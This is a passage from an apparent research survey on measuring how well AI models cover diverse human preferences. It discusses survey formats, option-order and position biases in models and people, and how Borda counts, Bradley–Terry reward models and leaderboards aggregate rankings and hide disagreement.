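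Suppose again that a grieving user could receive a religious reply, a secular one, a mixed one or just a helpline number. If she has a definite order of preference and answers consistently, each format for collecting her preferences narrows down that order by a different amount.

| What she does | Orders still possible, out of 24 | Pairs settled, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks her favourite | 6 | 3 |
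| Approves her top two | 4 | 4 |
| Picks her favourite and her least favourite | 2 | 5 |
| Ranks all four | 1 | 6 |
| Rates all four, with no ties | 1 | 6 |

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 24 possible orders of four replies were equally common, a full ranking would provide log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, while choosing only the favorite would provide log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Ranking takes more effort, however, and someone who sorts four replies by comparing two at a time may need five comparisons.

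A ranking can also record a preference that the person doesn't have. If she is indifferent between the mixed reply and the helpline, she must still rank one above the other, whereas she could give them equal ratings. Neither a choice nor a ranking shows whether she would be happy with her favourite. Approval votes do show this, at least roughly, but if she approves all four replies, they don't show which ones she prefers.

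Suppose a model gives only the mixed reply. Of 100 people, 20 like it best, and another 50 prefer something else but find it acceptable. Coverage is 20 percent if people choose one favourite and 70 percent if they approve every reply they find acceptable. In OvertonBench, participants agreed with about half of the statements from outside their own group. If each had picked one favourite statement instead, the data would have shown almost none of this agreement.

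*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites a 2006 finding by Smyth and colleagues that people endorse more options when they must answer yes or no to each one than when they tick all that apply. Replacing tick boxes with yes-or-no questions would therefore probably raise a coverage figure based on approvals.

It is less clear whether researchers should collect ratings or comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and that a comparison does little to identify the best items if it happens to be between the two worst. However, its ratings are a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas Kirk and colleagues considered their 100-position slider more demanding than a choice. Comparisons may be more reliable. According to *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social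 Science with LLMs* (2025), Carlson and Montgomery found that scores based on people's pairwise comparisons measured qualities of texts more reliably than experts' direct ratings did. This may not hold for preferences, because judging a text's qualities is different from saying whether one likes it.

Comparing replies also differs from ordinary chatbot use, in which a person usually sees only one. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research showing that people judge options differently side by side than one at a time. For example, a user might be content with a secular reply until she sees a religious one next to it. A survey that shows both would correctly record that she prefers the religious reply, but not that the secular one would have satisfied her on its own.

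### Answers that people never see

When people rank or rate a set of candidate answers, their responses can't show which missing answer they wanted. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but can choose only between an apple and a banana. If she picks the apple, the dataset correctly records that she prefers apples to bananas, but a model trained on many such choices would learn to offer apples.

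Asking her to rank the fruits would not help, because she would have only the same two to rank. Low ratings for both, or a choice of "none of these", would suggest that something was missing, but not what it was. The researcher would have to let people describe what they want or include a mamey from the start.

The set of candidate replies can distort the results even if it includes every kind of answer. Suppose 60 percent of people want a secular reply and 40 percent want a religious one. With one reply of each kind, the secular reply wins by 60 to 40. With three similar secular replies and one religious reply, the people who want a secular reply may split evenly, giving each secular reply 20 percent. The religious reply then wins with 40 percent. Grouping similar replies before counting fixes this, but only if the researcher knows which differences matter to people.

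Zhang and colleagues point out that decades of survey research have shown that preselecting the options can strongly affect results, but that researchers working on preference learning have largely overlooked this.

People are also sensitive to the order of options. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) gave people and models randomly ordered lists, and found that position influenced people's selections more than it influenced most models' selections. Randomising the order for each participant prevents this effect from favouring one answer overall, but the effect still adds noise to each person's choices.

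### Judging a stranger's prompt

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, unlike participants in the five-country survey. Someone who wrote a prompt knows what she wanted and will notice if a reply doesn't provide it, whereas someone judging replies to a stranger's prompt has to guess what the stranger wanted and may rely more on general features such as length or tone.

Unlike PRISM, however, datasets with shared prompts can show people disagreeing over the same replies. In Community Alignment, the dataset that accompanies Zhang and colleagues' survey, at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies.

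A study could combine the two designs by having each participant write a prompt, judge four replies to it, and then judge four replies to another participant's prompt. The prompt's author and one other participant would then judge each set of replies. Comparing their ratings would show if authors care more than others about, say, whether a reply is religious. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

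### Five ways to question a model

*SP-Rank* (2026), a dataset of human rankings, includes many participants' own votes and their predictions of how the group would vote. People can easily tell the two apart, since someone may favour one option but expect another to win. The two are easier to confuse with models, because researchers can obtain what look like a model's opinions in several ways.

| Method | What the researcher records |
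|---|---|
| Option-letter probabilities | How likely the model's next token is to be A, B, C or D |
| Repeated sampling | How often each answer appears when the model answers the same prompt many times |
| Stated estimate | The percentages a model writes when asked how a group of people would answer |
| Stated ranking | The order in which a model puts a set of answers |
| Open-ended reply | The position that a reader or a model judge finds in free text |

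Sampling a bare option letter many times at temperature 1 reproduces the model's letter probabilities. The other methods can give very different results.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) used a biased coin to show that the way a model's answers are collected changes the result. They told a model how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model gave to "H" and "T" were badly wrong, even though the prompt contained the right ones. The results were much more accurate when they asked the model for 30 flips in a row or for the percentages themselves.

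They then asked five models how groups such as Republicans, women or people in a particular country would answer questions about politics, values and books. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the groups' actual answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Stated estimate | 30 answers in a row | Option-letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
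| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same share would have scored 0.363 (lower is better), beating every score based on letter probabilities. The models put most of the probability on one or two options, while people's answers were more spread out. On the questions about American opinions and books, people who tried to guess each group's answers scored 0.250, slightly worse than GPT-4's 0.204. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's better score encouraging, since people are known to be poor at predicting the views of the opposing party.

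These results affect how to interpret the early opinion-poll studies, which used letter probabilities. For instance, Durmus and colleagues' model gave a probability of only 1.35 percent to putting the economy before democracy, but it might still have estimated public support for that view to be higher, or included the case for the economy in a longer reply.

### Knowing a range of answers and giving it

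A model that estimates people's views well may still give almost everyone the same answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested how Llama 3.3 70B distributes travellers from Indianapolis among possible destinations. Asking for one destination 300 separate times produced only two airports, while asking once for a whole distribution produced about 35. The two methods could therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about the model's range. The separate requests are much closer to what 300 users would see.

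In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared stated estimates with letter probabilities on questions from the World Values Survey. They told three models to respond as a typical member of a given country. On 37 percent of the questions, the option with the largest share in a model's estimate was not the one it was most likely to choose. The estimates were closer to people's actual answers overall, mainly because they were more spread out. The two methods were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer.

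A spread-out estimate can also score well without reflecting anything the model learned about the population. When Liu and colleagues named no country in the prompt, the estimates from OLMo 3.1 32B matched Mongolia second best among 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so any fairly even estimate would have been close to them.

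Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, had found a similar problem with letter probabilities. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US government survey on topics such as income and health insurance. The models tended to favour the option labelled "A", whatever answer it stood for. After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, most models' answers were close to evenly split among the options. The models appeared to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers.

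Liu and colleagues propose blending the two distributions to keep the model's most likely choice while making the spread more realistic. This may be useful for simulating surveys, but it would not help measure coverage, because the blend represents neither the information a model has learned nor the answers users get from it.

### Multiple choice and free text

Letter probabilities are also a poor guide to what models write. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Without an instruction to pick an option, four models never gave a valid answer, and no model gave valid answers to more than 76 percent of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides. Overton pluralism calls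 for answers like these, and a forced choice eliminates them.

The researchers also asked two of the models to write longer pieces, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model changed in the other direction on any statement. The format therefore seems to have encouraged agreement in multiple choice, disagreement in free text, or both, regardless of the content.

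Small changes in wording mattered as well. In multiple choice, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". Its answers contradicted each other in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Free text reduced this number only to 13. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, in *Break the Checkbox*, also found that models matched cultural surveys better when they did not have to pick an option.

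Röttger and colleagues tested models that are now old, but format still affects newer ones. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, tested ten models on the same 48 questions in five equivalent formats. How often a model chose to act changed by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI.

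Khan and colleagues tested how question format affects the cultural values that language models appear to hold, using five leading models of the time and 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of the option's text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers who use only one format could therefore mistake its effect for a cultural leaning.

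In another experiment, the models judged pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking the models to compare two letters instead of rating each separately significantly changed their average preference on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking them to give reasons before rating also changed it significantly on three. Reasoning first does not reliably make models' answers more like people's. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which simulated Korean shoppers buying instant noodles, found that it made the distribution of answers less like the human one.

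Khan and colleagues also examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They found unequal preferences when the model had to favour one country, but when they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. The forced choice therefore produced a ranking that the model would not otherwise have given. The model may still treat countries unequally in practice, since its training may only have taught it to avoid such comparisons.

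### Option order

Order effects are a particular problem for research on coverage because they can look like diverse preferences. Suppose a model always picks the first of four options. If a researcher shuffles the options and pools the results, each answer will appear about a quarter of the time. Coverage will seem complete even though the model's choices depend only on position, and a user who asks an open question may get the same answer every time.

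Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, measured how common such instability is. They gave more than 30 models 24 questions from the European Values Study, each with five answer options. They put the options in all 120 possible orders, used eight languages and made small changes in formatting, which produced 5,760 versions of each question. Only seven models gave their most common answer in over 40 percent of versions on average, when picking at random would give 20 percent. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59 percent.

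Consistency depended heavily on the question. All seven models consistently rejected the idea that employers should favour men over women when jobs are scarce, but their answers varied much more on whether work should come before spare time. A researcher who saw only the pooled answers might conclude that the models represent several views about work, when much of the variation came from how she asked the question.

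In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of obtaining survey answers, using ten models and 32 million simulated responses. They reversed the options or replaced the options' text with letters, then checked whether the models still gave the same answers. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with the usual letter-probability method, 0.60 with stated distributions, 0.74 when the model had to return one valid option in a fixed format, and 0.76 when it answered freely and then classified its own answer.

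Ahnert and colleagues point out that consistency is not always desirable, because a short description of a person is rarely enough to predict their answer. But variation in a model's answers should reflect differences between people rather than whether "agree" is listed before "disagree".

Averaging over option orders often helps. In *DelegationBench*, balancing the order of the four options brought every model's answers closer to the distribution of human votes, though the improvement for Gemini 3.6 Flash was close to zero. Some results hardly depend on order. In *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-written messages change what people meant to say, reversing the options changed one summary measure only from 0.570 to 0.584.

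### Asking models for rankings

When a model ranks a whole set of answers at once, the ranking always looks coherent, even if a different presentation would have produced a different one. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) describes a way to check this. The researcher shows the same candidates in M shuffled orders and calculates, for each pair,

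q(i, j) = (number of rankings that place i above j) / M

A value near 0 or 1 means the model orders the pair consistently, while a value near 0.5 means the order depends on the presentation or chance.

Position effects can be small on average. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), model judges produced 15,000 rankings of five answers each. Depending on the position, the answer shown there came first 17.9 to 22.4 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected without a position effect. But opposite biases can cancel out in an average. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) found that some judges favoured one position while others favoured another.

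The effects can be much larger in comparisons of two texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of comparisons in which models saw each pair in both orders. Position determined the choice in 8 to 84 percent of pairs, depending on the set, with a median of 40 percent. Showing both orders keeps position from favouring either text but pulls the result towards an even split. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B compared its own product descriptions with human ones, it chose its own 83 percent of the time in pairs that position did not decide, but only 63 percent of the time overall.

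The order of the answers could also have affected the 41 percent estimate, because Zhang and colleagues' judge compared answers in pairs too. It saw each pair in both orders, and the share of pairs on which its two verdicts conflicted would show how many of the models' scores depended on the rule for resolving conflicts.

Scores are not necessarily more informative than comparisons. Gondara and colleagues had three model judges evaluate 15,406 answers in five formats. The judges used a scale from 0 to 100 so unevenly that it was equivalent to a scale with only 7 to 12 equally used levels. When the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, at least two answers tied for the top score on more than three-quarters of the prompts.

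Rankings of values also depend on whether a model can decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because too few clear choices remained for a reliable ranking.

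Some models' choices do not fit any single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare every pair in sets of 50 items, and controlled for order, wording and labels. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. Random errors around a single ranking could not explain how common such cycles were.

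Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several coherent rankings, and so could express plural preferences. But in their results, several models also seemed to have three or more rankings of American cities by population or atoms by half-life, which have only one correct order. Multiple rankings can therefore come from inconsistent guessing as well as from different values. Even if they do reflect different values, only a comparison with people can show whether people hold those values.

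### What a coverage study needs to report

Readers can interpret a coverage figure only if they know how the researchers questioned people and models. For people, a study should report who wrote the prompts, what participants judged, how they responded and whether they could reject every answer. Participants in the five-country survey could not reject every answer, while those in OvertonBench could rate every answer low. For models, the study should report what the researchers asked them to produce, how many times they asked, and who or what scored the replies.

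A study should also report how it ordered the options, how it treated ties, refusals and neutral answers, and whether it asked a model for its own answer or for an estimate of other people's. *DelegationBench* recommends reporting how much results vary between formats, since no format was best on every measure. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance. Otherwise, a researcher could try several formats and publish only the results that make a model look most or least representative.

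## How combining many people's rankings hides disagreement

A developer usually trains one model for everybody, and a leaderboard shows one order. Somebody therefore has to choose a rule for turning many people's rankings into a single result. Suppose that 100 people rank a secular, a balanced and a traditional reply to the same prompt:

- 40 people rank them secular, balanced, traditional.
- 35 people rank them traditional, balanced, secular.
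- 25 people rank them balanced, secular, traditional.

### Four ways to combine the rankings

The simplest rule counts first choices. A *Borda count* also uses the lower ranks, by giving a reply one point for every reply that a person puts below it. With m replies, the total for reply a is

Borda(a) = Σᵢ (m − rankᵢ(a))

where rankᵢ(a) is the reply's position in person i's ranking. Under *pairwise majority*, two replies face each other at a time, and the one that more people prefer wins. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each reply a score r and assumes that the chance of a random person preferring a to b is

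P(a ≻ b) = exp(rₐ) / (exp(rₐ) + exp(r_b))

The researcher then picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the traditional reply's score is set to 0 here.

| Rule | Secular | Balanced | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Borda points | 105 | 125 | 70 |
| Pairwise votes won | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry score | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0 |

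The secular reply wins on first choices. The balanced reply wins under the other three rules, and head to head it beats the secular reply 60 to 40 and the traditional reply 65 to 35. Nobody ranks the balanced reply last, but a model that always gave it would give only 25 of the 100 people their favourite.

The Bradley–Terry scores fit the votes fairly well. They predict that balanced beats secular 57 percent of the time (the true figure is 60), balanced beats traditional 68 percent of the time (65), and secular beats traditional 62 percent of the time (65). But a good fit to these votes doesn't show how many people hold each ranking.

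### Distance from the combined ranking

The *Kendall distance*, the number of pairs that two rankings order differently, is one way to measure how well a single ranking represents people. With three replies, it runs from 0 to 3. The combined ranking (balanced, secular, traditional) is at distance 0 from the group of 25, 1 from the group of 40, who swap the first two replies, and 2 from the group of 35. It therefore covers 25 people if coverage requires an exact match, 65 if it allows a distance of 1, and all 100 if it allows a distance of 2.

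The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a distance of 2 means disagreeing about two of the three pairs, and two rankings picked at random differ on 1.5 pairs on average. The distance also counts swaps at the bottom of the list as much as swaps at the top, although a user who sees only one reply cares mostly about the top.

No other single ranking covers more than 65 people within a distance of 1. But the ranking "secular, balanced, traditional" and its reverse together cover everyone within that distance, and match 75 people exactly.

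Finding such a pair requires knowing each person's ranking, or at least several of their choices, not just the totals for each pair of replies. In a second hypothetical population, 60 people rank the replies balanced, secular, traditional; 35 rank them traditional, secular, balanced; and 5 rank them secular, balanced, traditional.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer balanced to secular | 60 | 60 |
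| Prefer balanced to traditional | 65 | 65 |
| Prefer secular to traditional | 65 | 65 |
| Rank balanced first | 25 | 60 |
| Rank balanced last | 0 | 35 |
| Covered within distance 0, 1, 2 | 25, 65, 100 | 60, 65, 65 |

The two populations have identical Borda points, pairwise majorities and Bradley–Terry scores, because all three depend only on the pairwise totals. But in the first population the balanced reply is a compromise that nobody hates, while in the second it is the favourite of a majority and the last choice of a third of people. The two populations would look the same in a dataset with one comparison from each anonymous person.

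### What preference training averages

The reward models that developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback are usually Bradley–Terry models fitted to many people's comparisons at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what such a model learns when something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing, is missing from its input. They define the Borda count of a reply as its average chance of winning a comparison:

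BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here |A| is the number of possible replies and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. They prove that the reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). The proof assumes conditions that real training meets only roughly: unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing every pair, and a reward model that can give any reply any score, with a small penalty on extreme scores.

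Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose that 80 of 100 users each gain one point of benefit from the other content, while the remaining 20 each gain 50 points from learning about the grant. Mentioning the grant produces 1,000 points in total and leaving it out produces 80, but users prefer leaving it out by 80 to 20, so a chatbot trained on their preferences would mention it less.

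Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned order still matches the order of average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, under mild conditions on that distribution. In the grant example, the distributions are not the same, because people differ far more about the grant than about the alternative.

They prove that a reward model can get the order of some pair of replies wrong even when, for every pair, most of the feedback favours the reply with the higher average utility. More generally, no deterministic method can always rank replies by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

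A Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 100-person example, the 40 people who like the secular reply best could falsely rank the balanced one last. If between 21 and 34 of them did so, secular would win. If all 40 did, the plan would backfire and traditional would win by 110 points to 105. People who compare replies for pay probably seldom think this way, but an organised group could.

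As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested these models on Anthropic's comparison data, in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reply itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained on the helpfulness data and 77% for one trained on the harmlessness data, but only 53% for one trained on both. This drop revealed a conflict that single scores would have hidden. However, the conflict came from two different sets of instructions, and disagreement between people given the same instructions may be harder to detect.

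### How much satisfaction averaging can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad the result can be. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and follows her own Bradley–Terry model, preferring x to y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

A larger β means that she picks the reply she likes better more reliably. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility that any model could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people may end up with half the satisfaction they could have had. The results use the quantity

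D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(β). A newer method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly D(β). The Borda rule has a distortion of at most D(β)², as does standard training when nothing restricts which replies the model may give. For large β, the distortion of both is at least about β, or twice the best possible.

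| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, D(β) | Upper limit for Borda, D(β)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Reliable choices make things worse because inconsistent choices carry information about how much people care. Someone who barely prefers one reply will often pick the other, while someone with a strong preference almost never will. When everyone reliably picks the reply they prefer, mild and strong preferences produce the same choices.

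Even at moderate values of β, the votes can hide a much better reply. Suppose β is 5 and 20 percent of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80 percent value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. Supporters of the special reply pick it 99 percent of the time, and the others still pick it 38 percent of the time because their preference is weak, so it wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other replies are also evenly split. The votes therefore don't distinguish the special reply from the rest, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that D(β) is a limit for every method.

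In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to its starting version. Under that restriction, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the worst-case distortion of standard training grows exponentially with β. If the two replies in each comparison are not drawn independently, that distortion has no upper limit that depends on β alone. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as standard training in this analysis.

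These worst cases don't show how much satisfaction current models lose, and they concern average utility, not coverage. Nash learning searches for a mix of replies that no other mix beats in pairwise votes. In the 100-person example, the balanced reply beats both others, so without restrictions the method would always give that reply, and 75 people would still never get their favourite.

An alternative is to give different users different mixes of replies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two replies and two equally common types of people. One type values the first reply at 1 and the second at 0, and the other type values them the other way around. Any single mix of the two replies has an average utility of 0.5. If each user's type is available to the model, the average can reach 1, because each user can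 get the reply they value.

Their training method extends the limit D(β) to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but halving a group's size roughly doubles the number of people needed in the sample. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group got about 93 percent of the satisfaction its own best mix would have given it, compared with about 78 percent under Nash learning.

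The method requires information about which groups each user belongs to, both during training and afterwards. If group membership does not help predict what people want, the worst case is no better than before. The averaging problem also remains within any group whose members disagree.

### When raters disagree about the same reply

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement among raters change a trained model. The 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each read five replies to prompts about gender. They rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies. About three people rated each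 reply, and they gave different ratings in 85 percent of cases.

The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization. They combined the ratings in five ways. The table shows how each method would treat a reply that three people rated 1, 1 and 5, and how much, on average, it lowered the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

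| Method | Ratings kept from 1, 1, 5 | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 1 and 5 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 2 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 1 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | None | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53 percent better than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and not just noise. Their results support a narrower conclusion, since averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it reduces them to one number per reply, as majority voting does. The improvement seems to depend on whether dissenting ratings have any influence.

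The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while merging them leaves at most one for each of the 1,761 replies. Keeping only the replies with unanimous ratings would leave roughly 260, if raters disagreed on 85 percent of them. But quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because averaging did much better than majority voting even though both should leave similar amounts of data.

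The rating scale mattered less. Training on the full five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a two-point scale. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

The models' scores also depended on whose ratings the researchers used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These differences are smaller than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote.

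GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers and agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. More importantly for coverage, the experiment measured whether answers became less toxic, not whether they represented more people. A model that learns from every dissenting rating can still give everyone the same kind of answer.

### How much each group counts

Researchers who report results by group still have to combine them if they want one figure. If a share w_g of the population belongs to group g, and c_g is the coverage within that group, the overall figure is

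Coverage = Σ_g w_g · c_g

Wu and Bodhwani point out that this kind of formula works only if everyone belongs to exactly one group. With overlapping groups such as women and conservatives, it would count conservative women twice.

The weights can reflect the size of each group or treat all groups equally. Suppose an answer represents the secular and balanced groups in the 100-person example but not the traditional one. Its coverage is 65 percent when weighted by size and 67 percent with equal weights. If a researcher splits the secular group into two groups of 20 people, and the answer represents both, the equal-weight score rises to 75 percent. If the researcher instead splits the traditional group in two, the equal-weight score falls to 50 percent. The score weighted by size stays at 65 percent in both cases. OvertonBench's unweighted score likewise depends on how many groups the software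 finds.

Sampling also affects how much weight each person gets. The five-country survey recruited 3,000 people in each country, so pooling the responses without reweighting gives an adult in Italy roughly 20 times the weight of an adult in India. This would matter most on topics where the countries differed.

Near-identical replies can also change the result. Suppose the candidates include two versions of the secular reply, and everyone ranks the first version just above the second. The first version then gets 205 Borda points and the balanced reply gets 185, so secular wins although nobody has changed their mind. (If people ordered the two versions by coin toss, each version would get about 155 points and balanced would still win.) Under Borda, adding a similar reply can therefore help the original win, whereas it would split the vote if people picked only one favourite.

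In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard reward-model training is sensitive to near-duplicate replies. They propose weighting each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closer to it than to any other reply in the dataset, so that two near-duplicates together get roughly the weight of one. Their proof that this method is robust to near-duplicates assumes that each person values similar replies similarly.

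In a test with descriptions of Paris, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave the highest scores to descriptions that mentioned romance, but after near-duplicates were added, it favoured those that mentioned art. The weighted version's scores hardly changed. The researchers caution that the test does not show how common the problem is in practice. However, near-duplicates are probably common in preference datasets, because models tend to give very similar answers to the same prompt.

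### A leaderboard with voters in 116 languages

The website Arena, formerly LMArena, shows a user two models' replies to a prompt the user wrote and asks which is better. It combines the votes into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) examines how well one ranking can represent these votes. Its data had 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, and covered 116 languages and 52 models, the newest from July 2025.

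They found that 72 percent of the votes with a winner were each offset by an opposite vote on the same two models. (The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, nearly two-thirds.) The overall ranking gave the winning model at least a 70 percent chance in only about one vote in ten. The models at the top of the ranking were also close to tied. They note that just 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's website, which they convert to a 53 percent chance of the first beating the fiftieth. The chance would be 57 percent under the scale defined elsewhere in the paper, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one.

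The cancellation figure can be high even when a clear majority prefers one model. If 64 percent of voters prefer one model and 36 percent the other, 72 percent of the votes cancel. In the 100-person example, 73 percent would cancel if each person voted on all three pairs, even though everyone has a definite ranking. But a figure of 72 percent could also arise without any disagreement between people, if the better model gave the better reply to 64 percent of prompts. Arena's data do not identify voters, and Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate differences between people from inconsistency within one person.

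To find patterns in the disagreement, they sorted the votes by language, language family, type of task and combinations of these. They fitted a separate ranking to every group with at least 50 votes, which gave 389 rankings including the overall one. In rankings for a language or language family, the scores were much further apart than in the overall ranking, and these rankings gave higher probabilities to the winners of their own group's votes. Sorting by task alone made little difference. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the language family rankings, and Grok 4 came last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa.

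Some of this contrast probably comes from small groups. A ranking of 52 models has 51 score differences to adjust, so it can fit almost any set of 50 votes, even random ones. The researchers also tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. Scores were more widely spaced for language groups than for random groups of votes, which suggests that language matters, but only if the random groups were equally small.

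Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings, which they call a portfolio. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the losing model a probability of winning of at most λ, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. One of their two search methods starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes. The other uses integer programming to look for the smallest portfolio that reaches a chosen level of coverage.

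With λ apparently set to 0.35, five rankings covered over 96 percent of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21 percent. At this setting, the first method chose the rankings for Thai, creative prompts in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. The researchers conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

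The result does not support that conclusion. Each vote is a single comparison, and at least one ranking in a varied set will nearly always agree with it. With five random rankings, at least one would put the winner above the loser in 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 percent, of votes. If the rankings' scores were far enough apart, almost all of those votes would count as covered. Even two opposite rankings with widely spaced scores could cover nearly every vote. Testing the conclusion would require collecting several votes from each person and checking whether a single ranking in the portfolio predicted all of them.

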